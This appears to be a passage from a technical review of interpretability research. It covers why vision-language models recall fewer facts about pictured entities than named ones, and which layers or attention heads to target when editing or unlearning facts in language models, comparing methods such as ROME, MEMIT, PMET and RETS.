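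This analysis covers 100 questions that each model answered correctly, so it doesn't explain why the LLaVA models fail. These models may recall some facts through alternative paths in later layers, like those Hochman and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. LLaVA-MORE is built on a version of that model.

The second method used linear probes to predict which of 50 kinds of things a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply somewhere between the middle and late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well from the start. Venhoff and colleagues trained the probes on vectors averaged over the question's words, so the probes show when the identity of the pictured thing reaches those words. It may be available at the image positions earlier.

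### Supplying the missing MLP outputs

If LLaVA fails because the early MLP layers don't recognise the picture, giving it the outputs they would have produced for the name should help. For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly and its text backbone correctly. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the backbone on the question with the name, such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", and save what its early MLP layers write at the name's tokens.
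2. Choose where to put these outputs in the vision-language model, which has no tokens for the name. The researchers used gradients to estimate which starting position would move its answer most towards the backbone's.
3. Run the vision-language model on the picture, replace its MLP outputs at the chosen positions, and check whether the answer is now correct.

This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Putting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%.

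The position matters, but the random baseline achieves nearly half of the improvement without a well-chosen one. One explanation is that the early MLP outputs at the glacier's name already contain "Argentina". Later heads could then read the attribute from many different positions, so the patch would supply the answer instead of repairing the lookup. A control that patches in MLP outputs from an unrelated entity would show how many wrong answers change simply because the intervention disturbs the model.

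The 35% is probably too high, because the researchers reported the layer range that worked best for each model and chose the position by how much it favoured the backbone's answer, which was correct for all of these questions. The result still shows that LLaVA's later layers can use the backbone's early MLP outputs, but not that those outputs are missing because recognition comes too late.

*Back-patching* tests that explanation more directly by taking the vectors at the image positions from later layers and inserting them into earlier layers in a second run. If the model has recognised the glacier by the later layers, the early MLP layers could then retrieve facts about it. Back-patching corrected only 13% of the answers, slightly fewer than random patching did.

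This is only weak evidence against late recognition because of the layers the researchers chose. In the two smaller LLaVA models, the vectors came from layers 6 to 16, possibly before recognition was complete. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the researchers inserted the later vectors into layers 13 to 23, so the vectors skipped the earliest MLP layers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also found that back-patching had limited benefit for factual recall, although it closed 32% of the gap between pictures and text over a range of tasks. The paper suggests that the model may need more processing at the question's words to identify the entity.

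### Early recognition removes little of the gap

To measure when information leaves the image positions, Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify a picture and, partway through the model, replaced all the image vectors with those from another picture. When they made the replacement at any layer up to 14, the model always named the second picture. For example, it named Spotify even though the question tokens had been able to attend to a picture of LeBron James for 13 layers. The answer switched to the first picture when the replacement came at about layer 20. The information that decides the answer therefore leaves the image positions after the middle of the model.

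The model can recognise some pictures without all those layers. In another experiment, the researchers kept the image vectors fixed from the input to layer 20, so that the language model could read them but not process them further. Of the entities they normally recognised, two versions of LLaVA-MORE could still identify almost 50% with one vision encoder and over 30% with another. For these entities, the vision encoder's output already contained enough information for the language model to identify them without processing the image vectors further in those layers.

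If late recognition caused the loss in recall, the gap should be much smaller for entities that a model recognises early. The table compares entities that the models could identify when the image vectors were fixed before layer 5 and entities that needed more layers. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model and entities | Name | Picture | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
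| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 41% |
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 45% |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP, early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 44% |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP, late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 50% |

The gap was larger in percentage points for entities recognised early. But the models could recall more facts about these entities, and lost a slightly smaller share of them. By either measure, early recognition removed little of the gap.

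Cohen and colleagues suggest that the entity's identity is available early but doesn't reach the question tokens until later. This fits the probe results, but the early MLP layers also process the image positions, so they should be able to look up facts about an entity that is already identifiable there. Perhaps the delay is only part of the problem, and the image vectors identify the entity in a form that later layers can read but the early MLP layers can't.

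Ashok and colleagues found that when a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model answered multiple-choice questions, correct answers gained most of their probability at the final token in layers 15 to 25, whereas wrong answers built up later. A linear probe at layer 20 flagged failures with at least 92% accuracy on four datasets, but only 64% on a fifth, more varied one. These results are consistent with late recognition, but any low-confidence answer might build up later.

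### Conflicting evidence from 2026

In *Too Late to Recall*, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are the models that recognise pictures early, but Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) find evidence in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that both recognise them slowly. They gave models a false statement in text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", followed by the tower's name or picture and a question about its location. They used only entities the model could recognise and facts it could recall without the false statement.

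The models often followed the statement when given the name but answered from stored knowledge when given the picture. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time with the name and 83% with the picture. When asked for an artwork's artist, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the stored answer 4% of the time with the name and 52% with the picture. But birth years showed little difference in most models, and Gemma-3-27B had no consistent bias towards stored answers for pictures.

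To explain the difference, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the entity's positions from attending to the false statement. When the entity was named, this strongly increased the model's preference for the stored answer. The increase largely disappeared when they restored the MLP outputs from the normal run, which suggests that attention to the statement normally weakens the MLP layers' recall. When the entity was shown in a picture, blocking attention had only a small effect. But removing the MLP outputs at the image positions reduced the preference for stored answers, so these layers were supplying facts about the pictured entity.

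In their account, the model recognises the picture too slowly to connect it with the statement before the MLP layers begin to recall facts. Back-patching from the second half of the model into the first layer reduced the rate of stored answers nearly to the rate for names, which supports this explanation. However, the rate could also have fallen because back-patching damaged the picture's representation, since a model that can't recall the fact may repeat the statement.

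The two studies may be measuring different thresholds. A model could recognise a picture early enough for its MLP layers to recall a fact, but too late to detect that the prompt contradicts it. Whether recognition counts as late would then depend on what the model has to do next. It may also depend on the picture, since *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that representations of entities in Qwen3-VL peak at either layer 19 or layer 33, and suggests that the layer may depend on the entity.

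Gemma's equal scores with names and pictures may also hide failures on individual questions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two other models on Cohen and colleagues' dataset. In 14.4% to 21.0% of cases, the model recognised the picture but gave the right answer only when the question also named the entity. In about another 37%, the model was wrong even with the name.

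These results could still be consistent with an average gap of zero. Vo and colleagues count answers that improve when the name is added, but not answers that get worse, and some answers would change after any rewording. Their recognition test is also easier than asking for a name. The model only had to confirm the correct name and reject three others, so it may have identified the entity less precisely than the question required.

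### Naming the subject before answering

If the main difficulty is linking a picture to stored facts, a model should do better when it writes the entity's name first, because the early MLP layers can then process the name as ordinary text. Venhoff and colleagues used a reasoning prompt that asked for a description of the picture, the entity's name and some background knowledge before the answer. With this prompt, Pixtral-12B and GPT-4o closed their gaps completely, and Pixtral-Large came within one point of its backbone.

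The LLaVA results were mixed. Reasoning halved the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but LLaVA-MORE gained no more than its backbone did, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point while its backbone gained five. Venhoff and colleagues say that reasoning often made that model's replies less structured. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored eight points higher than its backbone, which access to the backbone's facts can't fully explain. The picture may contain useful clues, or the model may have learned more facts while training on pictures.

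In Paraselli and colleagues' experiment with false statements, reasoning didn't reliably remove the gap in stored answers between pictures and names. The gap remained at 27 percentage points in Qwen and 31 in Ministral-3-8B. It fell to 16 in Gemma, mainly because the model gave more stored answers when it saw the name.

Newer models that reason at length before answering seem to fail mostly at recognition. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of four such models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Another language model read the models' reasoning and judged that 76.3% of the errors came from misidentifying the entity in the picture. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly.

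This doesn't contradict *Too Late to Recall*, which discarded misidentified pictures and so measured only what happens after recognition. Min and colleagues' models can also write the name in their reasoning, which gives them a way around late recognition. Distinctive details helped them most, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. Adding one to the reasoning before the first wrong guess raised recognition by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture.

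### From whole layers to individual heads

Most of this evidence concerns whole layers. Venhoff and colleagues' attribution scores combine all the heads in an attention layer, and Cohen and colleagues replaced entire vectors at the image positions. Paraselli and colleagues also blocked attention in every head of a layer. These experiments can't show whether a head that writes "basketball" when given Michael Jordan's name would also write it when given his photograph.

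Studies of individual heads mainly examine how models use what is visible, and a head that finds the glacier in a photograph may not be one that helps produce the answer "Argentina". *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) identifies "visual heads" by how much they attend to the image. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that this attention doesn't necessarily indicate how much a head contributes to identifying an object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes heads that attend to the parts of an image containing the object the model needs to describe, and *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports that models need a small set of heads to find the region a text refers to.

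Indirect evidence suggests that the last stage of recall works similarly for pictures and names. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* finds that when models identify objects, the question's meaning reaches the final token before information from the image does. This resembles the order in GPT-2, where the relation arrives before the subject. *Same Task, Different Circuits* finds that models use separate sets of components for pictures and text, but the components that process the question and produce the answer have largely equivalent functions. The main differences in function are at the positions that contain the picture or the corresponding text. Extraction heads may therefore be able to read a pictured subject once its attributes are available in a suitable form, even if different heads read its name.

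## Where to edit a fact: lookup layers or extraction heads

If extraction heads read what earlier layers have written at the subject, there are two obvious places to change a fact. To make a model answer "baseball" instead of "basketball" for Michael Jordan, a researcher could edit the MLP layers that add the sport at the last token of his name, or the heads that carry it to the final token.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) predict in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the two edits will have similar effects on the training prompt but different effects on other prompts. Editing the extraction heads leaves "basketball" in the vector at the name, so other heads may still read it when the question is in another format. Editing the MLP layers, which they call the fact lookup mechanism, changes the vector itself, so it should change the answer in every format.

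This assumes that all formats depend on the same lookup. The athlete experiments in Pythia support this, since the sport could be read at the athlete's name even without a question. But Hochman and colleagues found alternative computation paths for most facts in Llama 3.1 8B, so an edit could also miss a path that another format uses.

### Choosing the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They used 1,567 athletes from Nanda and colleagues' dataset, and CounterFact facts for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

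For the athletes, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport after each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Some attention heads above layer 2 also affected how well the probes could read the sport. The researchers edited only MLP layers because these heads could have other functions.

CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they used path patching in two steps:

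1. Patch the direct route from each head and MLP layer to the logits, and measure the change in the right answer's lead over a wrong one. The components with large effects form the extraction mechanism.
2. Patch the routes from each MLP layer into the extraction mechanism. The MLP layers that change the lead by more than 0.02 this way are the lookup layers.

The alternative is to score every component by its effect on the final answer, however that effect arises. Guo and colleagues call this output tracing and tested two versions, *causal tracing* (the restoration test with noise on the subject) and attribution patching. Such tests can give a high score to a late component that turns "basketball" into the right logit, and may give low scores to early layers when the lookup is spread over several of them. In Gemma-7B, both versions favoured late MLP layers. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also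 picked out some of the lookup layers.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen weights, using the loss

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ trains the new answers, $L_{\text{keep}}$ preserves the other facts in the dataset, and $L_{\text{text}}$ preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of parameters. Two further baselines trained all MLP layers or the whole model.

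### Multiple-choice questions

In the main athlete task, Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes at random and reassigned each to one of the other two sports. Editing any of the selections of weights worked almost perfectly on the training prompt. On multiple-choice questions with four sports as options, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport on average over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. This is the clearest evidence for the prediction. The other models included some edited at randomly chosen MLP layers, so the advantage doesn't come only from leaving attention alone.

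The lookup layers also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact. For paraphrased prompts, they did best when the researchers edited all the facts together, but a random selection of components did better when the researchers split the edits into four successive groups of 16. In a separate experiment that set weights to zero instead of fine-tuning them, the researchers found no significant differences on paraphrases or on similar facts about other subjects.

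The advantage was also small when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or American football player to golf. Most selections performed about equally, though the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

In another task, the model had to forget that basketball players play basketball, without learning a new answer. The table shows how often it still gave the original answer and how accurate it was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

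| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the fact disappears from the original prompt but mostly survives in the other format, as Guo and colleagues predicted for extraction edits. However, training the whole model came within nine points of the lookup layers, and both results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. A model could also do well here by never answering "basketball" for anyone, which wouldn't lower its accuracy on the retained athletes because they play other sports. This would work less well on the task with individual athletes, where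 the model has to keep giving the right sport for everyone else.

### Retraining and probes

Guo and colleagues tested whether an edit removes a fact or only hides it. They split the athletes whose facts they had edited in half, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. If the old associations are still in the weights, restoring access to some of them may restore access to the rest.

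After edits guided by causal tracing, this recovered up to 63% of the forgotten sports, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But training the whole model, all MLP layers or random selections gave results close to those for the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using causal tracing to guide edits than for choosing the lookup layers over no localisation. The test sets were also small, with 8 athletes for the smaller edit and 32 for the larger one.

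The test was uninformative for the other tasks. When all the edited athletes had played the same sport, every model recovered it completely, as expected after retraining on half of them. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%.

The researchers also trained probes on athletes whose sports they hadn't edited, then applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes still read the original sport in early layers, with peak accuracy close to 100%. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes read the original sport least often and detected the new one earlier. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model, all MLP layers or random MLP layers gave similar results.

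Part of this contrast follows from the architecture. Changing the weights of layer 20 can't affect a vector at layer 8, so any edit confined to late layers leaves the early probe results unchanged. The probes confirm that the old sport is still present, as the prediction requires, but only the multiple-choice and retraining tests show that the model can still use it.

### No test of the extraction heads alone

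None of these comparisons includes an edit to the extraction heads alone. The case against editing these heads depends on how much of each selection belonged to the extraction mechanism, which also includes late MLP layers. The table shows these shares for the edits of 16 CounterFact facts.

| Weights open to training | Extraction heads | Extraction MLP layers | Lookup MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
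| Attribution patching | 50% | 60% | 9.1% |
| Causal tracing | 30% | 30% | 36.4% |
| Lookup layers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The extraction heads are a small part of the mechanism, with about 27 million parameters, compared with about a billion each in the extraction MLP layers and the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 8 million parameters in extraction heads and 411 million in lookup layers. If edits based on causal tracing don't carry over to other formats, the heads could be the reason, but the late MLP layers are at least as plausible an explanation.

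A weight that was open to training also didn't necessarily change much. Guo and colleagues addressed this with the experiment that set weights to zero, about 6 million for each method. They conclude that output tracing and whole-model editing affect a larger proportion of the extraction mechanism than of the lookup layers. This is true of attribution patching, which removed 0.60% of the extraction heads' weights and 0.12% of the lookup layers'. But causal tracing removed 0.11% of the extraction heads' weights, 0.13% of the lookup layers' and 0.15% of the extraction MLP layers', so its bias towards extraction is slight and appears only in the MLP layers.

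Whole-model editing removed the largest share of the heads' weights, 1.3%. Yet training the whole model was among the more robust methods in the tasks of forgetting basketball and resisting retraining. Those tasks were different, and fine-tuning may change different weights from those removed here, but the results make it hard to blame the heads in particular.

A direct test would train only the extraction heads, separately train an equally small set of weights in the lookup layers, and compare the results on the same multiple-choice questions. The outcome may depend on what the heads do. If a head translates "basketball" into a word in the same way for every player, as the Pythia results suggest, changing it for Michael Jordan alone would be difficult, but the head would be a natural place to turn every basketball player into a golfer. That may be why the choice of weights mattered so little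 in the task that changed a whole sport.

### Editing methods that use attention

Many editing methods already change MLP layers at the subject. The best known is ROME, which treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that maps inputs to outputs. It changes this matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{C^{-1} k_*^{\top} \, (v_* - k_* W)}{k_* \, C^{-1} k_*^{\top}}$$

where $k_*$ is the input that the matrix receives at the last subject token, $v_*$ is an output that leads the model to the new answer, and $C$ summarises the inputs the matrix receives on ordinary text. Multiplying $k_*$ by the new matrix gives exactly $v_*$, and inputs unrelated to $k_*$ give almost the same output as before. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

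*PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined whether edits should change attention weights as well. It followed the final token through GPT-J on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's input with its attention and MLP outputs. After layer 15, the MLP outputs settled in a stable direction, while the attention outputs kept changing. The paper concluded that attention mainly holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, plus a small amount of factual knowledge. This evidence is indirect, because how much an output changes between layers doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

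PMET searches for changes to both the attention output and the MLP output at the last subject token, but uses only the MLP change to update weights. In an experiment with 10,000 edits in GPT-J, updating the attention weights too raised success on paraphrases from 92.8% to 93.5% but lowered specificity, the share of facts about similar subjects that stay intact, from 71.4% to 68.6%. Experiments with fewer edits also showed a small gain and a larger loss. These results are a reason not to edit attention weights, but they concern attention that helps build the subject's vector, so they are little evidence about the heads that read this vector at the final token.

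Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, came closer to editing at the extraction site. They changed a single MLP layer, in the upper half of the model, so that it produces the new answer at the last relation token, which is usually the final token. They wanted to avoid a side effect of editing at the subject. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model's output also gave his team as Shanghai Shenhua. Their method, RETS, changed the language and kept his team as FC Barcelona.

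The table compares the two methods on CounterFact. "Other facts" is the share of unrelated questions about the edited subject for which the model's previous answer is still more probable than the inserted one.

| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
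| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0% | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 99.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, RETS | 98.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

The late edit carries over to paraphrases less well, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' prediction. But when the subject comes first, anything an edit adds at "Messi" is available to every question about him, so the edit can change other answers too. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer scored higher than the model's previous answer to an unrelated question in 59% of cases, and PMET did only slightly better. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) likewise suggests that edits can erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

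An edit that changes the answer in every format may therefore change answers to other questions. Guo and colleagues checked other athletes' sports, similar facts and general knowledge, but none of these tests focuses on other facts about the edited subject. Besides its problems with paraphrases, RETS produced less fluent text than ROME, and without an extra constraint to protect other subjects, its score for similar subjects in GPT-J fell to 23.7%.

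### When the old answer comes back

Edits at the subject can also fail when the prompt mentions the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) edited facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then put a short text before the question. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president named Joe Biden again when the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?".

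When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the question, the edited models gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME, 53% after MEMIT, 70% after PMET and 73% after AlphaEdit, a newer method. The same edits had succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases on the original prompt. The old answer would probably return less often for ordinary facts, because the researchers built the test from cases that met their definition of a superficial edit.

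Xie and colleagues then looked for the source of the old answer. At the last subject token, the added text weakened the new answer in early layers, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. At the final token, some attention modules in later layers strongly promoted the old answer. They conclude that certain late heads contain the original knowledge, which would explain why an edit to early MLP layers can fail to remove it.

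However, the added text always concerns the old answer and usually names it, so the heads could be copying "Biden" from the prompt instead of recalling him. The experiments on conflicting capitals have the same ambiguity. Naming a third person in the added text would help separate the two explanations, since a head that only copies should then favour that person.

Late attention also delivers the new answer after an edit. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how much each layer's attention and MLP output contributed to the old and new answers before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, their version of MEMIT changed only MLP layers 13 to 17, but after successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the new answer's gain. The three-stage account predicts this, because unedited heads should read the new attribute from the changed subject.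 However, the pattern was similar when the researchers stated the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, so it can't show by itself that the heads read from the subject.

Cao and colleagues used this result to design MEGA, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and modifies attention outputs and the residual stream while the model runs. A separate detector identifies whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, MEGA gave the new answer for 93% of paraphrases and ROME for 80%. MEGA also succeeded on all prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, while ROME succeeded on 36% of one set of these prompts and 7% of another.

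Late interventions can therefore work across different wordings, but the detector may explain much of this. SAKE, an earlier method with the same kind of detector, changes only the last layer and scored 99% on both sets of doubtful prompts. It reached 85% on paraphrases, so the choice of layers may account for the remaining eight points. MEGA's advantage disappeared on a second dataset, which tests other names for the subject and multi-step questions. It tied with SAKE in GPT-2 XL, and in Llama-2 7B it averaged 0.42, compared with 0.50 for ROME. The original fact also stays in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the added steps can recover it.

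### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) questions whether locating a fact helps with editing it. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used causal tracing to estimate how much information different MLP layers carried about each one. Then they used ROME to edit each fact in one layer at a time. If location matters, an edit should work better in a layer where tracing finds more information about that fact.

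The tracing results had almost no relationship to how well edits worked. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Since ROME scored above 96% in every tested layer except the last, much of the layer effect probably comes from its failure in the last layer.

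The result held for other editing methods, for paraphrases, for GPT-2 XL, and when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact. The tracing results helped most in an artificial task that closely imitated causal tracing, where they explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the other layers contribute. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, which needn't predict where an edit has the most influence. They add that in earlier experiments, editing MLP weights worked better than editing attention weights, even though tracing can show large effects for both.

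Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argue that a method based on the steps of recall can do better. The two sets of results are compatible because Guo and colleagues also found that almost any selection of weights worked on the training prompt. The selections differed in tests with multiple-choice questions and retraining, which Hase and colleagues didn't run.

The studies also differ in that Hase and colleagues asked whether the location of an individual fact predicts the best layer for editing it, while Guo and colleagues chose layers for whole groups of at least 16 facts. The results from Guo and colleagues suggest that lookup layers are a good place to edit athletes' sports in general, but not that finding where a model looks up Michael Jordan's sport would help to edit that fact.
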